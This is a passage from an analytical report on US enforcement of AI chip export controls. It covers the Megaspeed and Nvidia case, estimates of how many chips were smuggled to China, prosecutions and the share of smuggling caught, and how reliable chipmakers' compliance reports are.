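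Bessent said on November 13 that Treasury had pushed to blacklist Megaspeed and that "Commerce has the pen". Three days later Trump defended Lutnick but said he "might have delayed it". EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reported that Senator Maria Cantwell also challenged Commerce's handling of restrictions on the company. Bessent blamed Commerce, but the Defense, State and Energy departments also vote on the Entity List. None of the four departments has said publicly when it first favored a listing.

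BIS announced on November 23 that it was adding Megaspeed to the Entity List, according to *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026). It also added six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. All seven now need a license for anything covered by the EAR, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not find that any had taken place.

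That reason makes the delay harder to explain, because BIS may list a company that it reasonably believes to be a serious risk without proving that the company broke a rule. BIS acted seventeen months after its agents visited Megaspeed and ten days after Bessent complained. Secrecy is a weak explanation, because Megaspeed had known of the investigation since the visit. Prosecutors may still have wanted the company to keep trading so that they could watch its suppliers, or BIS may have received new evidence in the autumn of 2026. Nvidia's own block also made a listing less urgent, but it did not apply to server makers and resellers that already had chips to sell.

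Relations with Singapore improved after the publicity. *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) reports that a Singaporean minister discussed the case in Washington on November 12 and 13, and that both governments agreed to keep talking. *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (The Star, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong later said the two countries were setting up a mechanism to help enforce American chip controls. The two governments could presumably have taken these steps a year earlier with the same staff.

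Jensen Huang resigned in the second week of November, and Nvidia's board brought him back eleven days later. Trump said the board did "what we wanted them to do", according to PBS News' *Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia sparks fury in Congress* (2026). Trump took this public interest in who ran Nvidia while his Justice Department was investigating one of the company's customers. No evidence has emerged that he intervened in the investigation.

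Two House committees interviewed Huang under oath on December 1 and Teter on December 2, and Huang appeared before senators on December 3. Huang first told the House that nobody had brought the block on Megaspeed to his attention, then said he had learned of it at some point. Teter said he had told Huang "right away" and that Huang accepted the decision. Huang told senators that he had heard of the block from Teter but had learned the reason for it only that week. Teter also agreed with a lawmaker that no single person had been in charge of export compliance at Nvidia, a problem the company's new compliance measures will have to fix.

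In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), Moolenaar and Mast accused Jensen Huang of "willful blindness" and called on Congress to pass export control legislation by the end of the year. After Teter's interview, they added that Nvidia had contacted the US government in response to Alice Huang's request for information about Singapore's investigation. Lawmakers' descriptions of the testimony should be read with some care. Sharpe Research compared 32 of their statements about Teter's interview with the transcript and found that it flatly contradicted none of them, but judged 14 to be only partly right or not right as worded.

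By early December 2026 no one had reported any charges against Megaspeed, Nvidia or their executives.

### How the case bears on the four views

The Megaspeed case best supports the view that political decisions are to blame. Commerce knew about the company in 2024, visited it in June 2025 and had the legal power to list it, but listed it only after another cabinet member and several members of Congress had complained. However, Commerce may not have been the main obstacle. The Justice Department led the criminal case for more than a year, and most of its reasons are secret.

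The investigation's slow start gives some support to the view that BIS is too small. At least five months passed between its opening and the end-use check, and agents with more than twenty other cases each might well take that long. But nobody involved has blamed a lack of staff for what happened afterward, and the reported pause would have stopped the investigation however many agents were assigned to it.

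BIS says its own monitoring identified Megaspeed, which weakens the claim that the government cannot see where chips go. Still, investigators then had to ask Nvidia what it had sold, directly or through others, and almost two years after they began, BIS could publicly assert only a risk of diversion. If prosecutors have better evidence under seal, the government knew more than it disclosed. Otherwise, a records request, a site visit and help from a foreign police force did not establish where about $2 billion worth of chips had gone, and better tracking would have mattered more than a faster decision.

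Nvidia's block on Megaspeed can count in favor of company compliance. Even by Teter's later date, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 13 months before the government restricted it, when Megaspeed was not on any government list. But Teter also said that Nvidia's earlier review had raised no "red flags", although Megaspeed had no revenue and its ownership was unclear. By either date, Nvidia acted only after investigators had asked for its records.

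### Telling unwillingness from inability

A case like this waits for an agent to take it up, then for investigators to collect evidence, and then for leaders to decide. More staff shorten the wait for an agent and better data speed up evidence collection, but neither does much to speed up the leaders' decision. The public dates for Megaspeed give only the total delay, 17 months from the visit to the listing.

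Internal records could show how much of the delay in listing Megaspeed was due to political decisions and how much to other causes. Commerce should have records of when its staff first drafted a proposal to list the company, when the interagency committee received it and how each department voted. If the staff had a draft ready in the summer of 2025, their leaders held it back. If they finished it in November 2026, they more likely lacked time or evidence, or had stopped working on the case because Justice asked them to. Any written request from Justice should include the reason. It would also help to know whether agents ever sought a temporary denial order and, if so, who turned them down.

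Comparing Megaspeed with other cases would show whether it was treated differently. Its 17 months would be ordinary if BIS normally takes 15 months to list a company after a suspicious end-use check, but not if BIS normally takes four. An auditor could make the same comparison for licensing by counting how often leaders overruled staff who wanted to refuse a sale, and whether they did so more often for large American exporters.

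A larger BIS budget would be a rough test of this view. If BIS gets most of the agents it wants and caseloads fall by half, but finished proposals still wait as long for a decision, then a staff shortage didn't cause the delay. There are too few politically sensitive cases for this test to prove much about any one of them. An indictment would be more informative about Megaspeed, because prosecutors normally set out the shipments and messages they rely on. If that evidence was already in Nvidia's records when BIS requested them in May 2025, it would suggest that officials could have acted much sooner. The delay would be easier to defend if investigators obtained the evidence only in 2026.

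## How much is diverted and how much is caught

Modest improvements at BIS may be enough if the government already catches most smuggled AI chips, but if it catches only one in fifty, doubling that share would barely reduce smuggling. The case for the penalty system depends on the share being high enough to deter smugglers, while people who think the government cannot track chips expect it to be low.

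The existence of chip smuggling into China is no longer much disputed, but the amount is. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive told senators on December 3 that he believes smugglers are taking computers with his company's chips into China.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

In October 2023, two researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated a 50% chance that smugglers would bring more than 12,500 AI chips into China in 2024. Their later paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), raised the median estimate for that year to about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

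Grunewald and Fist reached their estimate mainly by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 sellers advertising banned Nvidia chips online and verified 25 of them. The researchers assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each moving between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 130 chips, which comes to 117,000 chips a year. The researchers also gave a 20 percent chance to another route, in which up to ten Asian cloud companies buy tens of thousands of chips each and pass on at least 40 percent of them.

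Sales per seller are the weakest assumption. Press reports implied an average of about 200 chips a year, and 75 sellers at that rate would sell only 15,000. At the top of the assumed range, the same 75 sellers would sell 900,000. The average from press reports could be too high, because journalists tend to hear about unusually large orders, or too low, because the most professional smugglers probably avoid journalists. Grunewald and Fist thought they had probably understated the difficulty of smuggling, because they modeled how it could succeed rather than how it could fail.

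As a check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000. They warned that some listings were probably fake and that the largest deals would not appear there.

Newer estimates count computing power as well as chips, because smugglers have moved to more powerful models. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese-technology newsletter ChinaTalk, points out that the unit ignores memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is. ChinaTalk's estimate projects forward from the CNAS figure for 2024, so it does not independently confirm that figure.

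*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate. It estimates the number of diverted chips in two ways, from resales and from exports. For the resale estimate, Epoch extended the CNAS method to 2025 and allowed for bigger sellers between April and July of that year, when more than $1 billion worth of chips were smuggled, according to the Financial Times. For the export estimate, it added up every public allegation of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered that total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and raised the result to account for undetected schemes.

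| | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch, export end | Through 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch, resale end | Through 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch, combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

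The export-side estimate is weakest where it scales up from detected diversion to total diversion. Epoch assumed that investigators and journalists had detected about 25 percent of diversion, with a possible range of 10 to 80 percent. It based the 25 percent figure partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may have little in common with chip smuggling. The same allegations imply eight times as much smuggling if 10 percent was detected as they do if 80 percent was. Epoch's combined range is narrower than the range from either simulation, partly because Epoch averaged the two, which narrows the range without adding evidence.

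Two cases account for about 89 percent of the computing power on Epoch's list of export allegations. One is a prosecution over servers made by the American company Super Micro. The other concerns Megaspeed, which had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could locate about 86,000 of them, and Epoch allowed for the possibility that none of the other 50,000 or so had gone to China.

Epoch's median estimate is about 466,000 physical chips, with a range of 211,000 to 1,086,000. For comparison, Nvidia had shipped seven million chips of its two most recent generations by October 2025, according to a separate Epoch AI analysis. An earlier Epoch AI article had put the number of smuggled chips in the tens of thousands. The estimate has risen since then partly because of new evidence and partly because smuggling increased. Epoch estimates that 169,000 chips arrived in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025.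 The smuggling figures don't include chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

### What prosecutors have found

The Commerce and Justice departments said in November 2026 that prosecutors had charged seventeen defendants in six investigations since President Trump returned to office. The charges involve "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors" (Department of Justice), and one case accounts for most of that value.

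| Case | Charges made public | Shipments | Value alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liaw, Chang and Sun (Super Micro servers) | March 2026 | 2024 to 2025 | $2.5 billion bought, of which at least $510 million specifically alleged to have gone to China |
| Lui (EarthMade Computer) | October 2026 | 2023 to 2024 | More than $300 million |
| Hsu and Hao Global ("Operation Gatekeeper") | December 2025 | October 2024 to May 2025 | At least $160 million, including attempts |
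| Ho, Raymond and others (Janford Realtor) | November 2025 | From October 2024 | About $3.9 million |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | March 2026 | Attempted, through Thailand | "Millions of dollars" |

Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang Chang managed its Taiwan office. Prosecutors say the two men and a broker, Ting-Wei Sun, had a Southeast Asian company order servers as if for its own use, then repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the conspirators set out thousands of non-working replica servers for Super Micro's auditors in August 2025. They later used some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, and surveillance cameras recorded them preparing for it by moving serial-number stickers with a hair dryer.

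Prosecutors have disclosed much more about how this scheme worked than about how investigators found it. The March announcement does not explain what first made officials suspicious. Epoch notes that BIS had put a hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian company long before the charges, so the government already suspected the buyer.

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a defendant, Shuwei Shao, who would be the eighteenth if the departments' count was still current. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges diversion on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. This appears to be the first time American law enforcement has formally linked Megaspeed to smuggling, according to Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026). Super Micro's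 compliance staff had put a hold on Megaspeed in February 2025. Liaw allegedly got around the hold by asking Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Sun has pleaded guilty and Liaw not guilty, while Chang and Shao are fugitives.

In the EarthMade case, prosecutors say Greg Lui used false paperwork to send servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. The FBI says he sold them to the Chinese government (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Some of the evidence may have come from a conversation abroad. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that a co-conspirator told a Malaysian official that a Chinese buyer had received 27 of the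 servers.

Operation Gatekeeper produced the largest publicly reported seizure, more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company pleaded guilty in October 2025, two months before officials announced the operation (MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025)).

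The schemes in the two smaller cases at least partly failed. In the Janford case, named after a Florida company, 400 older A100 chips reached China before law enforcement disrupted two further exports (Department of Justice). Tom's Hardware put the value at $3.89 million. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes the other case, an attempt to buy chips from a California hardware company.

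### The share caught

Comparing these cases with the estimates requires converting dollars into chips. A Chinese company ordered 2,400 H100s from a smuggler for $120 million, or $50,000 each. But that is a smuggler's selling price, and the sums in indictments are often what the conspirators paid for servers before marking them up. Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or about $35,000 per chip if each server held eight. Epoch's figures for the Super Micro case, 80,000 chips for $2.5 billion, imply $31,250 per chip.

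The four cases with stated values total about $2.96 billion if all the Super Micro servers went to China, and $0.97 billion if only the $510 million worth specifically alleged to have gone there did. Dividing each sum by a price per chip, and then by Epoch's low, middle and high totals, gives these shares.

| Chips in the American cases | If 211,000 were smuggled | If 466,000 | If 1,086,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
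| 19,500 ($0.97 billion at $50,000) | 9% | 4% | 2% |
| 59,000 ($2.96 billion at $50,000) | 28% | 13% | 5% |
| 95,000 ($2.96 billion at $31,250) | 45% | 20% | 9% |

The highest share is about 25 times the lowest. Uncertainty about the total number of smuggled chips contributes a factor of five, uncertainty about the Super Micro servers a factor of three, and the choice of price a factor of 1.6. A trial could resolve much of the uncertainty about the Super Micro servers. The table omits Singapore's prosecution of three men over $390 million worth of servers. Including it would add two or three percentage points to the middle column.

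The middle column is partly circular because Epoch assumed a detection rate of about 25 percent to produce its totals. Its resale estimate does not use that assumption. Epoch estimates that the Super Micro servers amount to 141,000 H100-equivalents, which is 20 percent of the median resale estimate and between 6 and 61 percent across the resale range. Using the resale estimate therefore leaves the central figure about the same but widens the range.

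Catching between 4 and 20 percent of smuggled chips is probably not enough to deter smugglers if fines are the only threat. A smuggler who buys at $31,250 and sells at $50,000 makes a 60 percent profit before expenses. By the earlier formula, smuggling is then profitable whenever the chance of detection is below 23 percent, even with the maximum fine. The share of chips caught may also overstate the chance of catching a given smuggler. Super Micro servers make up 84 percent of the money in these cases, so the government could have caught a large share of the chips and still have missed most of the smugglers. The threat of prison is a stronger deterrent for people living in California or Texas than for fugitives in China.

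The share stopped before delivery is much smaller. Even if the $50 million seized in Operation Gatekeeper had all been chips at the lower price, that would be 1,600 chips. The Janford shipments that agents disrupted bring the total to fewer than 2,000, assuming each of the ten supercomputers involved had eight chips. That is less than 1 percent of Epoch's lowest figure for chips that got through.

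The comparison is somewhat unfair to the government because it leaves out secret seizures, sales that wary companies refused, and future shipments by people now under arrest. Breaking up a network that bought $2.5 billion worth of servers in two years could prevent more diversion than any warehouse raid. But the chips already shipped are still in China, and the known seizures give little reason to think that officials regularly intercept shipments.

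### Foundries and chipmaking machines

The estimates above leave out chips that a foundry makes for a forbidden customer. The dies that TSMC made for Sophgo, and that ended up with Huawei, may have mattered more than all the smuggled Nvidia chips. Grunewald and Fist, citing Reuters and CSIS, estimate that there were two to three million of these dies. Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors uses two dies, and about a quarter fail in packaging, so the dies would be enough for 750,000 to 1,125,000 processors. Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips is 466,000, although the best Nvidia chip is two to three times as powerful as the best Chinese one.

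Researchers can estimate the number of these dies far more precisely than the number of smuggled chips. The high estimate is only 1.5 times the low one. TSMC has records of how many wafers it made for each customer, and very few other companies could have made such dies, so those records could in principle supply the total. No equivalent record exists for servers that disappear from warehouses across Southeast Asia.

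BIS learned of the dies too late to stop them, though Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. Nobody outside the industry knows whether other front companies have done the same, so the share caught can't be estimated from this one case. But the government could look for others by examining the customer lists of a handful of foundries, which would be much easier than searching for thousands of resellers.

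Chipmaking equipment is even easier to track physically. The ion implanters in the Applied Materials settlement averaged more than $2 million each, and their destination was never in doubt. A manufacturer's own sales and service records show this kind of diversion, so investigators who obtain them can count the machines. An estimate of all illegal equipment sales would also have to include machines bought through fronts and parts sold separately, and the CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch figures cover neither.

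Discovering a diversion late does less damage when the goods are chipmaking machines than when they are short-lived AI chips. A machine works for many years and needs spare parts and repairs. American controls can cut these off, so the government still has some leverage over a factory even if it finds the machine there two years late.

### What a rise in prosecutions means

The two departments describe their seventeen defendants as evidence of an "extremely strong track record". FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) draws a less flattering conclusion from the Super Micro charges. FDD, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, is a Washington think tank that favors strict controls on China. The same indictment can support both readings, because the number of cases is a product:

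cases = smuggling schemes × share detected × share of those charged.

If the number of cases doubles, any of the three factors may have doubled. The last factor depends partly on staffing. Kessler's agents already have a backlog of leads, so hiring would probably produce more prosecutions even if smuggling were falling.

Delays between smuggling and prosecution also make the share caught harder to estimate. Lui's alleged shipments ended in 2024, and a grand jury indicted him in late September 2026. Charges brought in 2026 therefore reflect smuggling two years earlier more than current smuggling, and the share of any given year's smuggling that is caught keeps rising long afterward. In Epoch's model, the number of smuggled chips grew by two thirds between 2024 and 2025, so prosecutors could bring more cases in 2027 and 2028 simply because there was more smuggling to find.

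Random inspections would be the best way to tell better enforcement from more smuggling. BIS could draw 1,000 servers at random from manufacturers' sales records and look for each one. If 50 were missing, BIS could estimate that 5 percent of all the servers in those records were missing, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. That is far more precise than any estimate available now. Repeating the inspections each year would show whether diversion was rising. Checks on suspicious buyers cannot show this, because a high failure rate may only mean that BIS chose well which buyers to check. Inspectors would need host governments' permission, and they would have to switch the machines on or use location verification to avoid counting replicas.

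Comparing independent investigations gives an easier but cruder estimate of the total number of schemes. Suppose that journalists expose ten schemes, prosecutors charge six, and three are on both lists. The journalists found half of the prosecutors' cases. If they are equally good at finding other schemes, their ten are about half of the total, which is then about twenty. With only one scheme on both lists, the estimate would be sixty. In practice, investigators learn of some schemes from the press, and both groups notice the biggest schemes first. Both effects increase the overlap, which makes the estimate too low.

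Prices in China could also help show whether enforcement is working, because a banned chip should cost more there relative to its price elsewhere if smuggling gets harder. Grunewald and Fist concluded from press reports that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks, which suggests that smugglers met few obstacles. But Epoch thinks resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times what manufacturers charge. Analysts would have to track the same chip model over time and allow for licensed sales, which lower the price even if enforcement has not changed.

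BIS could also report, for each closed case, when the first illegal shipment left, when agents got their first lead and how many chips they stopped. A shorter delay between the first shipment and the first lead, and a rising share of shipments stopped, would be signs of better enforcement regardless of how many people prosecutors charged. By that standard, enforcement went better in the small Janford case, where agents stopped two of the four planned exports, than in the Super Micro case.

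## Whether companies' own reports can be relied on

Most of what BIS knows about where chips are comes from the companies that sold them. Exporters name the buyer, screen their own customers and decide whether to report their mistakes. Their reports help only if a company can find out where its products end up, looks, and tells the government what it learns. If a company's records could reveal 60 of every 100 diversions, and it found half of those and reported half of what it found, BIS would learn of 15.

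The most detailed evidence comes from *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The staff spent a year studying four large American chipmakers: AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments. They chose these companies because researchers kept finding their chips in Russian missiles and drones. They read thousands of pages of company and BIS documents and obtained each company's export data for Russia and ten other countries from 2021 to 2023. In February 2024 the subcommittee heard from three organizations that study the foreign parts in Russian weapons. In September it questioned witnesses from the four companies. Export Compliance Daily's *Four US Chipmakers to Testify at Senate Hearing* (2024) lists these witnesses, who included AMD's chief compliance officer and Intel's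 chief trade officer.

### What companies can know

A manufacturer can sometimes trace even an ordinary chip past its first buyer. Conflict Armament Research, a group that examines captured weapons, notes the maker, model number and other markings on a chip, then asks the manufacturer when it made the chip and who bought it. The answer may identify a distributor, whose own records may identify the next buyer. AMD's answers included the date of manufacture and, for some products, the distributor and the intended end user.

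The four companies differed widely in how they handled these requests and in how they checked themselves and their distributors.

| | Tracing requests | Checks on its own export compliance | Checks on distributors' export compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | Answered within about four months | No routine audits | Part of every distributor audit, but not every distributor every year |
| Analog Devices | 20 received, none answered by March 2024 | Reviews of parts of the program each quarter | Part of every distributor audit, but not every distributor every year |
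| Intel | 31 answered, most after six months or longer | Several audits a year, of unclear scope | No routine audits |
| Texas Instruments | More than 100 received, none answered by July 2024 | Fewer than a third of 15 sites reviewed in 20 months | No audits since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine |

Some of the silence may have an innocent explanation. Analog Devices said it contacted the tracing group in July 2024, after learning that the US government trusted the group. But the companies could not dismiss the chips as old stock. A witness from the group testified that a growing share of the American chips in downed Russian weapons were made after the invasion.

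In a more revealing exercise in early 2024, BIS gave each company customs data and asked it to compare the names with its customer records and any records it had of its distributors' customers. All four found buyers who might be diverting chips to Russia and took steps to stop selling to them. AMD then searched a commercial risk database, found 11 more buyers and told BIS immediately.

The companies' records contained the names of buyers, and the customs data helped show which were suspicious. The subcommittee blamed the companies for not making this comparison themselves, even though similar data had been available since at least mid-2023. The criticism is fair, but BIS also waited until two years after the invasion to ask them.

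Sometimes a company never collected the information BIS asks for. BIS once asked Texas Instruments who was meant to use the chips that a suspected Russian buyer had ordered on the company's website. Texas Instruments could supply only the buyer's online certifications, in which customers tick a box to confirm that the chips are not for military use.

### From missile parts to AI servers

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who led the inquiry, said at the September hearing that its conclusion "applies to the industry, not just to these four companies", according to a transcript by Rev. But the inquiry mostly concerned ordinary chips reaching Russia, the kind also used in household appliances. AI servers are far more expensive and have fewer buyers, so sellers can afford to check much more thoroughly.

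A maker of cheap chips can reasonably say that visiting every buyer would cost too much, but a seller of AI servers cannot reasonably make that excuse. Between January and October 2023, Russia imported $8.8 billion worth of high-priority goods, including chips, in more than 800,000 transactions that averaged about $11,000 each. The AI servers in the EarthMade case allegedly cost about $281,000 apiece. If sending someone to check a buyer's premises cost $5,000, that would be almost half the value of the average Russian transaction, but only about 0.02 percent of the value of an order for 100 AI servers.

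Sellers can still lose track of expensive goods. Nvidia could locate fewer than two thirds of the chips Megaspeed had imported. According to *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), Jensen Huang told senators in December 2026 that there are "sources of leakages" between Nvidia and the data centers.

A senator also asked Huang about cloud companies that rent out computing power, perhaps to customers linked to China's military. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) quotes him as answering that "obviously they're not my customers" and that knowing the end users is "a real problem for the world, for us". The problem is largely real, because a chip designer has no contract with someone who rents a server from its customer's customer. But three days earlier, Nvidia had said it would require cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software.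 Nvidia evidently has more influence over companies further down the supply chain than Huang's answer suggested.

The subcommittee wanted chipmakers to audit every distributor's export compliance once a year. An AMD official told the subcommittee's staff that such audits are "not difficult" and "scripted". Audits would probably catch careless distributors of both AI servers and ordinary chips, but they would be much less effective against deliberate fraud. If the charges in the Super Micro case are true, the company's auditors and compliance staff were trying to prevent diversion while one of its leaders was arranging it.

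### Why a company might not look

A company that looks for diversion may lose sales. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Analog Devices reviewed its compliance program and concluded that brokers and third-party websites posed a high risk. It stopped selling through them and set up a team to look for suspicious orders. The team blocked $66 million in sales in fiscal 2023. A competitor that did no such review could keep making similar sales.

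Sales data alone should have prompted the four companies to ask questions. Their combined exports to Kazakhstan were more than 550 times as large in 2023 as in 2021, and their exports to Armenia were nearly 12 times as large. The subcommittee's staff found few explanations other than the war. But most of the chips that reached Russia went through China and Hong Kong, where the four companies' exports had fallen, so a company watching only for sudden increases would have missed the main routes.

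In July 2023 Texas Instruments also received a warning that named the parts and companies involved in a suspected diversion and included photographs of boxes said to be bound for Russia. The suspected customer bought from Texas Instruments' largest distributor. Both the company and the distributor blocked the customer, but Texas Instruments did not audit the distributor to find out how the customer had got through, or look for other problems.

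The KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, published a report in June 2023 on the foreign parts in Russian weapons. Several financial institutions then asked how they could use its data, but no chipmaker did. US law requires banks to run anti-money-laundering programs and report suspicious activity, and in 2013 two agencies each fined TD Bank $37.5 million for failing to report such activity promptly. Chipmakers have no comparable duty, so the contrast is better evidence of the effect of having one than of bad character among chipmakers.

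In December 2024, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) published a second report, which found that BIS does not set requirements for what a chip company's compliance program must contain. BIS publishes recommendations and reviews programs on request, but it reviewed only four programs at chip-related companies between fiscal 2022 and May 2024. Most of the companies that ask are small or new. BIS had not reviewed the programs of any of the four large chipmakers since the invasion, and none of those programs fully followed its recommendations.

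BIS had also never punished a company for being aware of a high probability of a violation, although this counts as knowledge under the EAR. A company that ignored warning signs therefore had less to fear in practice than the rules implied. The later "reason to know" case against Cadence has probably made companies more cautious.

BIS officials accepted that they had the power to demand more. They preferred voluntary cooperation because they could ask companies for something specific and get it quickly, and because one rule would not suit manufacturers and distributors equally well. The subcommittee replied that large technology companies should have taken such obvious precautions without being asked. Its evidence gives some support to both positions, since it found that the four companies responded quickly to BIS's requests. Voluntary cooperation seems to work when BIS knows what to ask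 for, but it works badly for finding problems that neither BIS nor the company has thought to check for.

### Industry's case

Texas Instruments said that it opposes the use of its chips in Russian military equipment, that any shipments to Russia are illicit, and that it investigates and acts when it finds evidence of diversion (Madhani and Boak, 2024, *The U.S. is failing to block China and Russia*). Other chip companies could say much the same. They do not want to supply smugglers, and they cannot supervise every later owner of a product.

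Companies also have better information about their sales than the government does. The subcommittee acknowledged that government investigators could not examine 800,000 transactions a year on their own. Companies can also act sooner, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed, because they can refuse a suspicious order without proving anything.

For the Senate inquiry, staff chose four companies whose chips often appeared in Russian weapons, but large sellers' chips are likely to appear more often however careful the sellers are. The staff also compared the companies' compliance programs with BIS's recommendations and did not measure how many chips each company lost to diversion. According to the staff, AMD had the weakest internal audits but was the only one of the four to give useful answers to tracing requests. Nobody has shown which of these measures best predicts diversion.

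Unclear rules are another part of industry's defense. In 2024 GAO interviewed four chip companies, a lawyer who works for such companies and two industry associations about the rules of 2022 and 2023. It also analyzed 145 public comments. These are some of the difficulties that it heard about:

- The rules were so complex that two engineers could interpret the same provision in completely different ways.
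- Companies could not tell what some of the control categories covered, such as whether a particular appliance counted as a "computer".
- Some companies had thousands of suppliers, each with its own interpretation of the rules.
- BIS was slow to answer questions, and because it enforced the rules before the comment period ended, companies had little time to understand them.

Companies hired staff and outside lawyers to keep up with the rules, and some stopped exporting until they understood what was allowed. Others dropped customers they thought might worry BIS. The people GAO interviewed did not agree on which of these difficulties was most serious, and some said BIS had become better at dealing with them.

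GAO did not assess how effective the rules were, and companies that want looser rules have a reason to call them unclear. But the complaints are plausible, since Bosch's compliance staff confused two tests for years.

This confusion is mainly about whether a product needs a license. It does not explain why Texas Instruments left more than 100 tracing requests unanswered, or why smugglers repack servers in unmarked boxes. Clearer rules would therefore reduce honest mistakes, including some expensive ones, but do little to help BIS find out where diverted AI servers have gone.

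### What companies tell the government

Companies told GAO that they comply partly by reporting their own possible violations to the enforcement office at BIS. In January 2024 BIS changed how it handles these voluntary self-disclosures. Matthew Axelrod, then its head of enforcement, said the aim was to "clear out the underbrush" of minor cases so that agents could focus on those that deserved larger penalties. His comment suggests that many disclosures are about small errors.

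Neither GAO nor the subcommittee gives figures for how many disclosures BIS receives or how it resolves them. A total would not be very informative, because one case like Bosch's matters more than a hundred late filings. A more useful figure would be the share of violations BIS discovers by itself that companies had already reported. If BIS found 40 violations independently and companies had already reported 10 of them, companies would seem to report about a quarter of their violations. The true share would probably be lower, because large and conspicuous violations are easier for both BIS and the companies to notice.

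Without such figures, the only evidence is from individual cases. TSMC told BIS about the Huawei dies only after another company alerted TSMC to them. AMD found its 11 additional suspects after BIS sent it customs data. Bosch reported itself, but only after four years of illegal sales. Companies do sometimes tell the government what they know, even when this exposes them to penalties, but in these cases the information came too late to stop the first shipments.

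BIS can also test what exporters say about their buyers. According to the subcommittee's second report, about a quarter of end-use checks find a violation or false information, or leave officials unable to confirm what happened to the goods. BIS tends to check buyers it already has doubts about, so this figure cannot be applied to all declarations. When a check is unsuccessful, the buyer may have deceived the exporter too. But officials cannot rely only on a company's description of its customer when so many of the descriptions they check are false or cannot be verified.

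Industry's last argument is that treating companies as suspects will make them less open. BIS shared this concern and repeatedly told the subcommittee that asking the four chipmakers for certain records might discourage their voluntary cooperation. The subcommittee refused to narrow its requests and complained that BIS was asking Congress to look less closely at the companies BIS regulates.

During the year of the inquiry, all four companies started taking the steps BIS had asked for, and none withdrew. Texas Instruments began researching the tracing requests it had ignored. Six days before the first report appeared, Analog Devices said it would audit all its distributors every year. Blumenthal called its promises "a step in the right direction", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).

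These were public companies under scrutiny from a Senate committee, so they could hardly refuse, but a company that privately discovers a violation can keep quiet. If officials distrust companies more, they therefore have to keep the penalty reduction for disclosure predictable.

### Nvidia's new compliance organization

For AI chips, Nvidia's information matters most because the company designs so many of them. No single person at Nvidia was in charge of export compliance before the company began to reorganize in November 2026. On November 17, while Huang was out as chief executive, Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls. The committee has three directors, meets at least once a quarter and will hire outside experts in law, national security and trade compliance. Nvidia's trade compliance and national security teams were to report directly to the committee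 and to the interim chief executive.

On November 30, after Huang's return, Nvidia announced changes to its management. *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* (Morales, 2026) lists three new posts: a chief compliance officer, a chief security officer and a vice president for global intelligence and national security. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang describes only the compliance and intelligence posts as new, and says that the security chief will now report directly to him. The plan also includes on-site checks after shipment, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA Expands National Security and Export Control Compliance Plan* (2026).

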